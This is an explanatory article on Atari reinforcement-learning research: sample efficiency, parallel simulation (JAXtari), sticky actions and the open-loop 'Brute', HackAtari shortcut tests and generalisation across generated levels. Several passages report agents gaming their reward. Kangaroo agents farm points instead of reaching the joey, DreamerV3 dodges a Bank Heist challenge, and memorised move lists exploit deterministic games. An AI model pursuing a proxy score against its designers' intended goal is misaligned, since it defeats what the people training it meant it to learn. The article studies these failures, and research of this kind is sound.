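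The IQM discards the lowest quarter of scores, so it reflects little of how agents do on the hardest games. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested their agent, Wayfarer, on ten games where progress has been slow. Wayfarer learned from a single copy of each game, with sticky actions, for 200 million frames. Its IQM was 0.65, about the same as that of DreamerV3, which practised both on parallel copies of the game and in its learned simulator. No agent in the comparison scored above zero on Pitfall.

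Wayfarer does this well by learning options, which are skills that run for many steps before the agent has to choose again. In Private Eye, getting a gun takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. After 6% of training, a single Wayfarer option took the agent all the way to the gun.

### What many copies change

PPO adjusts the policy in rounds. In each round, under the common Atari settings that *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) uses as its baseline, eight copies of the game each play 128 steps. PPO makes four passes over the resulting 1,024 transitions in batches of 256, then discards them and starts again with the updated policy.

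A single copy would need 68 seconds of play to supply those 1,024 transitions, and many of the screens would be nearly identical. Eight copies each supply 8.5 seconds of play, from different points in different games. With 2,048 copies, a round contains 262,144 transitions, and random batches from it are about as varied as batches from a replay buffer. The transitions are also more recent, since the current policy produced all of them.

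Parallel copies therefore replace much of what DQN's replay buffer does, and if steps take little compute, there is less reason to reuse them. PQN, a 2024 version of Q-learning, has no replay buffer. It learns from parallel copies as they play and keeps training stable by normalising its network's activations.

Discarding data hurts learning more when rewards are rare. Random play in Montezuma's Revenge finds a reward about once in half a million steps, so 2,048 copies would find one roughly once every two rounds. PPO would train on the rewarded transition four times and then discard it. DQN would train on it about eight times, and an agent with prioritised replay could reuse it much more often.

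#### Why PPO stops improving

PPO limits how far the policy can move in one round. It divides the new probability of each recorded action by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Once this ratio leaves a set band, such as 0.9 to 1.1, the transition stops pushing the policy further in that direction. For example, if an action started with a probability of 0.20, its own good results stop raising that probability once it passes 0.22.

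Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, argue that PPO often stalls because it changes the policy too much based on too little data. In each round, PPO uses a sample of play to estimate how to improve the policy. As training goes on, these estimates become less accurate, and the policy keeps changing without getting better.

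The experiments used a simulated task with 512 different robot bodies. When an agent that had stopped improving was given a tighter limit on how far it could move from its earlier policies, it began learning again immediately. It ended up as good as agents trained under the tighter limit from the start. Loosening the limit brought performance back down, and if the limit was much too loose, no learning rate could make up for it.

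Adding copies helps in two ways. First, sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent copies, so going from 8 to 2,048 would cut it by a factor of 16. Second, if the batch size stays the same, each round contains more updates, so PPO compares the new policy with one that is older on average, which limits changes to the policy more. With over a million copies, PPO kept improving for a trillion steps in Kinetix, a set of two-dimensional physics tasks, where standard settings stall before ten billion. At Atari's 15 decisions a second, a trillion steps would take more than 2,000 years.

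### Two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames, on each of 26 games. That is 1.85 hours of play per game, one five-hundredth of what DQN used. PPO running 2,048 copies of a game in parallel would use up its 100,000 steps before completing its first round of data collection.

The human tester had about as much practice as the agent, so a human-normalised score of 1 on this test means the agent matched a person's score with similar practice. The person, however, had already seen balls, ladders and other video games.

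*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes the 26 games as not requiring advanced exploration. It would be hard to include many that do. For example, random play in Montezuma's Revenge finds one reward per half-million steps, so it has only about an 18% chance of finding any within the budget. But the list does include Private Eye, one of Wayfarer's ten hard games.

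The test usually runs without sticky actions, as in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026). John Carmack, the programmer known for Doom and Quake who now works on reinforcement learning, calls this unfortunate in his 2025 *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, because an agent can exploit a game that always responds the same way.

Breakout shows how much ground there is to cover in two hours. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference scores as 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human. The five agents compared in *NASDAQ* (2026) averaged between 10 and 18 points, which gives human-normalised scores of:

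(10 − 1.7) ÷ (30.5 − 1.7) ≈ 29% and (18 − 1.7) ÷ (30.5 − 1.7) ≈ 57%

Other agents do much better on the same budget. Feigenbaum and colleagues name Breakout as one of the games that agents now master easily enough to distort an average. Those agents train far more on each step.

### Training many times on the same steps

The replay ratio is the number of network updates per step of play. DQN's replay ratio is 0.25, or one update for every four steps. At that rate, it would make 25,000 updates over the 100,000 steps of Atari 100k. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a 2023 agent with a much larger network, does best at a replay ratio of 8, or 800,000 updates. With batches of 32, it would use each transition about 256 times on average, compared with eight for DQN.

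Heavy reuse makes overfitting more likely, and overfitting to the earliest data does the most harm. An agent that trains from the beginning with a replay ratio of 8 will have made 8,000 updates after its first 1,000 steps, all on data from mostly random play. The network can fit these data so closely that it learns poorly from the better data that arrive later. Nikishin and colleagues named this problem primacy bias in 2022.

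A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that it becomes worse at learning anything new. One cause seems to be that its targets keep changing as the policy improves. In *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025) isolated this cause by training a network to classify photographs, without any reinforcement learning. In one version, they shuffled which label went with which category every 20 passes through the data. Training went smoothly with fixed labels, but when the labels were shuffled, more of the network's units stopped responding to any input and its internal features became less varied. The photographs were the same in both versions, so changing targets are enough to cause the damage.

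BBF addresses this by periodically resetting part of its network to random weights. This erases some of what the network has learned but leaves the game running, unlike restarting the simulator from a saved state. The agent keeps its replay buffer, so the reset network can train on everything collected so far instead of building on a fit to the first few minutes of play. Like the passive agents in the previous section, the agent then learns from games it didn't play in its current form, but it soon resumes playing and can correct its mistakes.

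Carmack sees the success of resets as a bad sign. He writes in his notes that if wiping a network's weights makes it learn dramatically better, something fundamental about how these networks learn must be wrong.

A larger network alone does not solve the problem. When Feigenbaum and colleagues enlarged BBF's network from about 39 million weights to 210 million, its IQM on Atari 100k fell from 0.84 to 0.72. They then used a similar number of weights for five separate networks of the original size and averaged the networks' value estimates. This agent, MeanQ-BBF, scored 0.96.

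Averaging the five networks' value estimates reduces Q-learning's tendency to overestimate. If their errors were independent, averaging would shrink the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The networks share some of their errors because they learn from the same games, though each draws its own batches to keep the networks as different as possible.

MeanQ-BBF takes about eight times as much computing as BBF for a score 14% higher, and it did better than BBF on only 15 of the 26 games. The extra computing could be worthwhile if each step involves a physical machine, but not if a simulator can easily supply more steps. Its score of 0.96 also does not show whether it holds the record, because the researchers ran all their agents at a replay ratio of 2, below BBF's best setting, to save computing, and did not compare them with agents that practise inside a learned simulator.

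### Atari games rewritten for the GPU

Most neural networks train on graphics processors, or GPUs, while ALE runs on an ordinary processor, so screens and actions have to travel between the two at every step. JAXtari, which Delfosse and colleagues released in October 2026, moves the games onto the GPU as well. The team rewrote the games by hand in JAX, a library that compiles calculations on large arrays for GPUs, instead of adapting the emulator.

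Each JAXtari game is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, an observation and a reward. The state is an ordinary data structure that holds values such as the ball's position and the score, along with the key used to generate the game's random numbers. A GPU can apply the function to thousands of states at once. Drawing the screen is a separate operation, so the program can skip drawing frames the agent won't see and draw the rest directly at the small size the network uses, whereas ALE has to produce every frame in full.

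This design also gives a learner more kinds of access. A program can save a game just by copying its state, and it can write a new state, such as one in Breakout where the ball is already behind the wall. JAXtari therefore comes close to a generative model, as long as the learner requests states that make sense.

On one GPU, every game in the 15-game benchmark reached at least 1 million steps a second. Two fast versions of ALE for CPUs, ALE-VectorEnv and EnvPool, peaked at 360,000 and 280,000 steps a second on a machine with 128 CPU cores. The table below shows how long simulation would take at these speeds, excluding learning.

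| Simulator | Steps per second | Atari 100k | DQN's 200 million frames | Agent57's 78 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real console | 15 | 1.85 hours | 38.6 days | 41 years |
| ALE in 2012 | 1,500 | 67 seconds | 9.3 hours | 150 days |
| EnvPool | 280,000 | 0.36 seconds | 3 minutes | 19 hours |
| ALE-VectorEnv | 360,000 | 0.28 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 15 hours |
| JAXtari | 1,000,000 | 0.1 seconds | 50 seconds | 5.4 hours |

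The units behind the last three rows are uncertain. Delfosse and colleagues report steps per second, but their appendix defines throughput as frames per second. If the figures count frames, the actual times are four times as long as those listed, but JAXtari's lead stays the same.

Learning takes much longer than simulation. In JAXtari, PPO agents playing 2,048 copies of a game at once finished 100 million steps (400 million frames, or 77 days of play) in under an hour on every game, and in 32 minutes on average. At a million steps a second, running the games would take only 100 seconds of that. The usual PPO set-up on ALE takes many hours but runs only eight copies, so part of JAXtari's advantage probably comes from running more copies rather than from faster games.

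Agents that received object positions instead of pixels needed only eight minutes on average. Without rendering, simple games such as Pong ran at more than 100 million steps a second.

The extra play helps much more in some games than in others. In many games, scores level off long before 100 million steps. In Seaquest, PPO passed 150,000 points after 43 minutes of training, compared with a human reference score of about 42,000 on the original game.

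#### How close the copies are

Scores on JAXtari's Seaquest and the original are not strictly comparable, because JAXtari does not reproduce the console exactly. Its developers aim for "learning task parity", which means that games agents learn quickly in ALE should also be quick to learn in JAXtari, and hard games should stay hard for the same reasons. Learning curves should follow a similar course and end at scores of the same order of magnitude, and agents should discover the same tricks. A policy trained on one version may still fail on the other.

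The developers checked each game in four stages:

1. A language model wrote a specification of the game from ALE's documentation and the original Atari manuals.
2. A second language model compared the code with this specification, looking for missing rules and for rules that the specification didn't mention.
3. People reviewed the results and played the two versions side by side.
4. PPO agents trained on both versions with the same settings.

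In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, and reversing the direction of a row of ice normally removes one block from the igloo. The second language model found that in JAXtari's version, reversing a row no longer removed a block once the igloo was complete, an exception the specification did not mention. A person checked the original game and found the same exception.

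Small differences in timing, collisions and random numbers remain, and final scores of "the same order of magnitude" can still differ several-fold. JAXtari covers 45 games, so it can't yet replace the full set of 57. It seems better suited to comparing methods or testing agents on altered rules than to claiming a record on the original games.

### Are parallel copies an easier task?

Carmack argues in his notes that training on many copies of a game at once is easier than learning from one, because each update draws on more varied samples. He expects parallel training to be important for building more general systems and doesn't want researchers to give it up. But people and animals learn from a single stream of experience, and he argues that if an algorithm fails with one copy, it has a flaw that researchers should fix, not conceal by adding copies. He also points out that a graduate student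 can pick up most of these games in about an hour, while the standard budget amounts to more than a month of nonstop play.

Simulated steps take little compute wherever a good simulator exists, so compute seems to me little reason to limit them when the only goal is a strong policy for a simulated task. Beukman and colleagues' trillion steps show what agents can achieve with abundant simulated experience.

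Obando-Ceron and colleagues give several reasons to care about the number of steps anyway. Running thousands of copies takes a lot of computing power and energy, and each step of a detailed physics simulation takes far more computation than a step of Pong. They also say that algorithms that need huge amounts of simulated data rarely transfer well to the real world, and that agents that learn from less data tend to cope better with changed conditions. The points about computing and energy are straightforward, but the claims about transfer are harder to assess. More play can also expose an agent to more varied situations, and the amount of play alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

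An agent that learns from few steps may still be too slow for real tasks. An Atari game at normal speed allows 67 milliseconds per decision. In that time, an agent with a replay ratio of 8 has to choose its action and make eight network updates. Carmack reports that some of the new data-efficient agents are orders of magnitude too slow to keep up. They do well on a test limited to two hours of play only because the game pauses while they compute.

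Some improvements reduce both the steps and the time agents need to learn. Obando-Ceron and colleagues added a layer that divides a network's features into groups and makes the values in each group sum to one, so they can't grow without limit or all fade to zero. In PPO and two fast methods for simulated robots, agents with this layer generally needed fewer steps and reached higher final scores, and training ran as fast as before.

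## What agents learn from one unchanging game

In the standard Atari set-up, an agent practises on a single game whose rules, colours and opponents stay the same. A high score in that game can be misleading, because the agent may have memorised a sequence of joystick moves that happens to score well, or it may be responding to a cue on the screen that works only in this version of the game. Adding randomness to the controls exposes memorised sequences, but it does little to reveal or prevent reliance on such a cue.

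### Winning without looking at the screen

Almost all games in ALE are deterministic, so a list of moves that scores 500 points once will score 500 points every time. Machado and colleagues call a policy that plays such a list open-loop, because it ignores the screen. A closed-loop policy chooses each action in response to what it observes.

To show how far an open-loop policy can get, they describe the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit ALE's determinism. It works as follows:

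1. It keeps a tree in which each branch point represents a complete history, meaning every action and observation since the start of the game.
2. After each episode, it adds any new histories and the rewards that followed.
3. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the actions that lead to the highest return so far.
4. It replays the best route, with an occasional random action in case another route is better.

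Suppose the Brute's best game of Space Invaders scores 400 points. In a later game, it tries a different action at the 50th decision and finishes with 450. From then on, it repeats the first 49 moves, the new move and everything that came after. One trial is enough, because the same moves always lead to the same result. The tree also stores the screens, but they add no information, since the moves already determine them. The Brute doesn't generalise, so it treats two routes to the same screen as unrelated.

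In a 2015 comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues later ran the Brute on five games, for 50 million frames each, and compared it with DQN and a variant of Sarsa(λ). Sarsa(λ) is an on-policy relative of Q-learning, and this variant used hand-designed features of the screen. The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. On Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the Brute averaged about 1 point and DQN averaged 32. Random play almost never gets the chicken across, so the Brute probably found few successful routes to repeat.

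### How sticky actions work

Machado and colleagues wanted to stop this kind of memorisation without making the games harder for other agents. Their solution, sticky actions, leaves the game itself alone and changes only the moves that reach it. On each emulated frame, the emulator executes:

- the action the agent has just chosen, with probability 1 − ς; or
- the action it executed on the previous frame, with probability ς.

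The repeat probability ς is usually 0.25. With a frame skip of four, a new action has four chances to take effect before the agent's next decision. It starts late a quarter of the time and never starts about once in 256 decisions. The average delay is about a third of a frame, or 6 milliseconds. If the agent chooses the same action as before, the repeat makes no difference.

A memorised sequence is much more sensitive to these delays. Suppose it contains 20 moves that must each begin on exactly the right frame, and each differs from the one before. The chance that all 20 start on time is:

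0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

The sequence works about once in 315 attempts. If it can tolerate every move being one frame late, the chance rises to about 27%, and if each move can start on any of its four frames, to about 92%. But even small delays can ruin a longer sequence, because an open-loop policy can't correct for them. In Breakout, a paddle that arrives slightly late may send the ball off at a different angle, and the remaining moves will then no longer match the ball's position.

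The table shows average scores over the last 100 training episodes, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ) | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
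| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute scores about as low on Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders as the random player in the 2013 DQN paper. DQN's scores barely change, and Sarsa(λ) loses at most a fifth of its score.

Machado and colleagues trained separate agents with and without sticky actions, so their results show that DQN can learn with sticky actions, but not that an agent trained without them would cope if they were added later. An earlier experiment by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing this. Agents that had learned to exploit the deterministic games did much worse once the games included mild randomness. Agents trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust. Salimans and Chen's Montezuma's Revenge agent and the routes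 from Go-Explore's first phase were similarly fragile.

### Other ways to add randomness

Researchers had tried several other methods before sticky actions, and some remain in use.

| Method | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | The game runs for a random number of idle steps, often up to 30, before the agent takes over | Everything after the start is still deterministic |
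| Human starts | The episode begins at a random point from a person's game | The same, and scores from different starting points are not comparable |
| Random actions | A random action sometimes replaces the agent's choice | A single wrong move can be fatal |
| Random frame skips | Each action lasts for a random number of frames | The agent can't react until the action ends |
| Sticky actions | The previous action sometimes continues | What happens next depends partly on an earlier action, which the screen may not show |

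No-op starts prevent only the simplest kind of memorisation. If the game begins with 0 to 30 idle steps, it has at most 31 different starts, and a program could store a separate list of moves for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well with random starts. In Freeway, idle steps make no difference. Random starts also don't stop an agent from exploiting a bug with a perfectly timed sequence of moves, as is possible in Q*bert.

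The form of randomness also matters in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. A random action can send the character over the edge. A random delay is dangerous too, because the agent can't stop the old move until the delay ends. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to doing nothing before the character lands at the edge, and the old move will probably stop in time.

### Randomness in the game itself

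Sticky actions make the agent's control less reliable, but they do not add random events or hide parts of the screen. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, distinguish five sources of uncertainty. In their Breakout experiments, these take the following forms:

- **Unreliable actions.** A random action replaces the agent's choice 30% of the time. Sticky actions belong to this category too, but they disrupt play less.
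- **Random events.** When the ball hits a brick, there is a 25% chance that the brick survives and the agent receives no reward.
- **Changing rules.** After 300 steps, most of the area between the bricks and the paddle begins to hide the ball.
- **Information that is hard to extract.** This is the ordinary game, in which the agent has to work out what is happening from the pixels.
- **Missing information.** The ball is invisible in most of that area from the start.

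Two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, trained for 100,000 steps on different versions of four games, with three runs of each. Both agents learn a simulator and train their policies inside it. Because the agents trained on each modified version, the experiment measures how much harder the changes make a game to learn, not how well an agent trained on the normal game handles them.

Random events were particularly damaging in Breakout, where scores fell to 15% of their usual level. That figure is uncertain because DreamerV3's average on the ordinary game was 61, with a spread of 42 across runs. If the agents had played as well as before, the unrewarded hits should have lowered their scores by only about a quarter. A Breakout player loses a life by missing the ball. Scores fell less in Boxing, and Barsainyan and colleagues suggest that this is because a boxer can retreat and recover from a mistake,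 and because several of the game's 18 actions do similar things.

The agents' learned simulators also seemed to underestimate randomness. In one version of Bank Heist, the game teleports the robber to another city with probability 0.001. When the researchers repeated one action for 1,000 steps, the variance of the real game's states was about 300 higher than in the ordinary version, but the learned simulators' predicted variance was only about 0.01 higher. This test probably included just a few teleports, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain.

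An agent can score highly in a randomised game without coping well with uncertainty. Another version of Bank Heist hid the city blocks in 75% of frames. DreamerV3 averaged 850 points and STORM 43, but DreamerV3 had learned to stay near the city gates, rob the nearest banks and move on to the next city. This let it avoid most of the difficulty that the change was supposed to create.

### Following the wrong paddle

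In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle stays at nearly the same height as the ball. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball. The opponent's paddle position is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about.

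The shortcut is hard to detect in the ordinary game. Researchers sometimes map the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice. For Pong agents, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as you'd expect from an agent that plays properly, but they don't show how the network uses each object. A better test is to change the game so that an agent watching the ball would act differently from one watching the opponent.

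Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this with HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations spanning more than 33 Atari games. Since the games' source code is not public, HackAtari changes values in the emulator's memory while a game is running. In its "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only when the ball comes back. HackAtari does this by resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height on each frame while the ball is heading towards the agent.

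This change should make the game easier, because the opponent has less time to get into position. But PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, and DQN's from 19 to −15, where −21 means losing every point. The ball and paddles looked the same, so unfamiliar graphics can't explain the drop. IMPALA, a 2018 agent that learns from many copies of a game at once, fell only from 9 to 6. It played worse than the others in the ordinary game, but it seems to have relied much less on the opponent's paddle.

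HackAtari reports that these agents had trained with sticky actions at the usual setting of 0.25. Sticky actions prevent an agent from relying on exact timing, but they don't change the relationship between the ball and the opponent's paddle, so the shortcut works just as well with them as without them.

### Easier games and lower scores

The main experiment tested agents on 32 variants of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the originals, for 200 million frames each. Average performance fell on the variants for every type of agent.

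To check that the variants were not harder than the original games, the HackAtari researchers recruited people online and tested them on 15 games, with one variant of each. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variant for 15 minutes. According to the appendix, 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions. The main text gives 128 in one place and 134 in another.

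The table shows scores on the original game followed by scores on the variant.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: player in red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
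| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents' scores fell much further. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

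These percentages allow for the fact that some variants are easier or harder even for a random player:

change = [(variant score − random score on the variant) − (original score − random score on the original)] ÷ |original score − random score on the original|

Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO went from 38.6 points above random play to 5.6 above it, a fall of 85%. People went from 5.4 points above it to 8.4, a rise of 55%. Subtracting the random-play score can also turn a higher score into a decline. The ten games in which IMPALA lost more than half its score appear to include Bowling, where its raw score rose from 45 to 62 but random play rose from 63 to 90.

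The researchers chose 15 variants on which most agents had done worse and people seemed likely to do at least as well, so ten out of 15 is not an estimate of how often a small change will cause an agent to fail. Some of the other variants did little harm. When all the bricks in Breakout were red, PPO scored 413, slightly more than its usual 391. With the Space Invaders shields one pixel out of place, it scored 1,533 instead of 1,406.

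Delfosse and colleagues later tested a wider range of changes in JAXtari, their GPU version of the Atari games. They trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, then tested the agents on variants without further training. HackAtari can change only what a game keeps in memory, so it mostly removes or freezes things. Researchers can edit JAXtari's code, so they can also move the ladders in Kangaroo, replace the pictures of the characters or change the rewards.

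Most scores fell, and few improved. In several games, simplifying the game or changing its pictures was enough to make an agent that learned from pixels fail. Agents in Kangaroo and Bank Heist also found the same shortcuts in JAXtari as in ALE. But Delfosse and colleagues warn that not every modification is a meaningful test. Some change the goal or the best strategy, and an agent needs further practice to learn that an object which used to earn points now takes them away. The overall fall in scores therefore doesn't measure how many shortcuts the agents had learned.

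### Does failure show that an agent never learned the task?

HackAtari concludes that agents often choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The Pong result is strong evidence for this. But an agent that fails on an easier version of a game may still have learned to play the game, because some of these failures could have other explanations.

#### Unfamiliar pixels

A network that has learned to use the paddle in Breakout may fail to recognise it if its colour is changed to red. The red paddle behaves exactly like the original, and a person would find the difference trivial, but the network has never seen a paddle of that colour. Nothing in its training showed that colour could change without affecting the game.

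HackAtari also tested a version of PPO that saw only a simplified picture marking where the objects were, without their colours. Its Breakout score barely changed with the red paddle and ball, from 259 to 256, and it scored 96 in both versions of Boxing. This suggests that ordinary PPO failed on these variants mainly because it didn't recognise the objects. In Pong, although the simplified picture still showed the opponent's paddle, the agent's score fell only from 19 to 12, far less than ordinary PPO's.

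The simplified picture did not help in every game. In Freeway with stopped cars and Kangaroo without enemies, this agent scored zero, so colours were not the problem. It had trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, but lack of training probably doesn't explain these failures either, because it scored 33 on the original Freeway and 8,425 on the original Kangaroo.

#### Rewards that favour another strategy

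In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captured joey. She also earns points for punching monkeys and collecting fruit. The agents learned to concentrate on fighting and never reached the joey once the monkeys were gone.

The agents had learned to maximise the score, as their training rewarded them for doing, and punching monkeys earned points. They scored far more on the original game than the people in the study did, though a person would probably say they had missed the point of the game. Their failure shows a mismatch between the score and the goal a person would infer from the game, as well as an inability to adapt. Something similar may explain the scores of zero in Seaquest, since removing the enemies also removes the points for shooting them.

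#### What people already know

As in other comparisons with people, the participants already knew things that the agents didn't, for example that changing an object's colour doesn't usually change what it does. The comparison therefore tests this prior knowledge as well as the ability to learn from playing the game.

Participants also received written descriptions of the games, which the agents did not. The Freeway example in the appendix explains how to score and states that all the cars are stopped in the variant. However, the consent form describes the changes as unknown, and participants had to identify them afterwards, so it is unclear how much everyone knew before playing.

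Some of people's improvement may also have come from practice, because everyone played the variant last, after 25 to 30 minutes with the original. Practice seems unlikely to account for all of it. In Kangaroo, for example, the average score rose more than fivefold once the enemies were gone.

#### How well the agents still play

An agent can lose a large percentage of its score and still outscore people. When the paddle and ball were red, IMPALA lost three-quarters of its Breakout score but still scored 76 points. The people in the study averaged 10.3 on the same variant, and the professional reference score for the original game is 30.5. In Space Invaders with the shields moved by three pixels, IMPALA scored 8,252 and people scored 287.

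IMPALA's average across all the variants remained above the human expert level. However, that level came from professional players on the original games, and some variants offer more points. In Asterix, changing the hero to Obelix raised the score for random play from 219 to 2,063 and IMPALA's score from 3,543 to 240,218. The average is an interquartile mean, which excludes the top and bottom quarters of results, so a few scores like this can't fully account for it. IMPALA must have learned something that still worked in many of the variants.

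People scored higher on the easier variant of Pong than on the original, while PPO's score fell sharply. Both lost the variant by similar margins, with people scoring −12.2 and PPO −15. People had also lost the original heavily. Their improvement suggests that the variant is no harder, but it doesn't show that they had mastered either version.

#### What the training rewarded

In ordinary Pong, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle can score as well as one that follows the ball. If both methods lead to the same moves, they earn the same rewards, so nothing in training favours the one a person would consider correct, even over another 200 million frames of the same game.

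PPO learned Pong in the sense that it learned to beat one program, whose opponent always follows the ball. It did not learn a strategy that works when the opponent behaves differently, and its training did not reward one. The lazy-enemy test shows that PPO's success depended on the opponent's behaviour, which its score of 18 on the original game could not reveal.

Letting the agents practise the variants briefly would help to separate these explanations. If PPO recovered after a few minutes of lazy-enemy Pong, it had probably learned most of what it needed but was relying on the wrong cue. If it needed as much practice as a new agent, little of what it had learned was useful outside the original game. If the opponent's behaviour varied from the start of training, an agent that followed the opponent's paddle would lose points whenever the opponent stood still, so the reward would begin to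 favour watching the ball.

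## Training across many generated levels

Varying the opponent in Pong would remove one shortcut, but every other regular feature of the game would remain. A more ambitious approach is to write a program that generates a new version of the game for each episode. The agent can then train on anywhere from hundreds to millions of versions, and researchers can test it on others it has never played.

### Families of environments

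*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of related tasks as a family in which a context identifies each task. The context could be the random seed a program uses to build a level, a map of the level, or a list of physical settings such as friction, which engineers often randomise when training robots in simulation. It can affect the starting state, the rules, the rewards and what the agent sees, but not which actions are available. It can change only between episodes.

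The generalisation gap measures how much worse an agent does on members of the family it didn't train on. For a policy π:

gap(π) = average return of π over the training contexts − average return of π over the test contexts

The standard Atari set-up uses a single context for both training and testing, so the generalization gap is zero by definition, no matter how the agent learned to play.

A small gap can be misleading. An agent that acts at random does equally badly on both training and test levels, so its gap is about zero. The gap can also be small because the test levels happen to be easier. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents mainly by their return on the test levels, with the gap as an additional measure.

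Unseen levels can come from the same generator as the training levels or from outside its range. If a generator makes pits one to three tiles wide, a new level with two-tile pits is within its range, but one with five-tile pits is not. When training and test levels come from the same distribution, researchers can borrow tools from supervised learning. For example, *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) uses an upper limit on the gap between training and test performance, which earlier researchers adapted from supervised learning. Such results don't apply outside the generator's range, where an agent's success depends on what the new levels have in common with the training levels.

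In some families of levels, no single policy can always succeed on the first attempt. For example, two levels may look identical but have the coin behind different doors. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites one proof that, for certain families, an agent cannot find the best policy for each level without practice in that level, and another that a few attempts can be enough.

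### Atari's own variations

Many Atari cartridges contain several variants of a game. Players choose a mode and a difficulty setting on the console, which may change the speed of the cars or make the enemies invisible. ALE supports 414 of these combinations across 48 games. Their designers meant them to entertain people, unlike the HackAtari variants, which Blüml and colleagues created to expose shortcuts.

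In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames, a quarter of the usual number, and then tested it on other versions of those games. The table compares its scores with those of agents trained from scratch on the other versions for the same number of frames. All scores are averages over five runs.

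| Game and change | Default game | New version, no practice | New version, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: shields move | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders: aliens invisible until hit | 699 | 179 | 518 |

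In Freeway with heavier traffic, the trained agent scored 0.2, while an agent that repeats the same action throughout, without using the screen, can score 5.0. Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent at intervals during training. In the two versions with heavier traffic, its score rose and then fell as it continued to practise the default game. It first learned things that worked in all the versions, then adapted to details of the default game.

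They tried to prevent this with two standard methods from supervised learning. Dropout switches off random units in the network during training, and L2 regularisation penalises large weights. Together, the two methods raised the score in heavier traffic from 0.2 to 5.8 but lowered the score in Breakout with invisible bricks from 43 to 31.

The methods helped more when the agent could practise the new version. After 10 million frames of practice with heavier traffic, an agent that had trained on the default game with both methods scored 20.2. An agent that had trained on the default game without them scored 2.9, and one that started from scratch scored 0. An agent that fails at first on a new version may still have learned much of what it needs, but how much depends on how it trained.

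Atari games have fewer than ten of these versions on average, too few to show how many an agent needs. To find out, researchers turned to games with level generators.

### How many levels close the gap

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used small grid mazes in which an agent collects some objects and avoids others. They trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 mazes, with a maximum score of 2.1 in each. In the simplest type of maze, the three best agents that used convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, averaged:

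| Training mazes | Score on training mazes | Score on unseen mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

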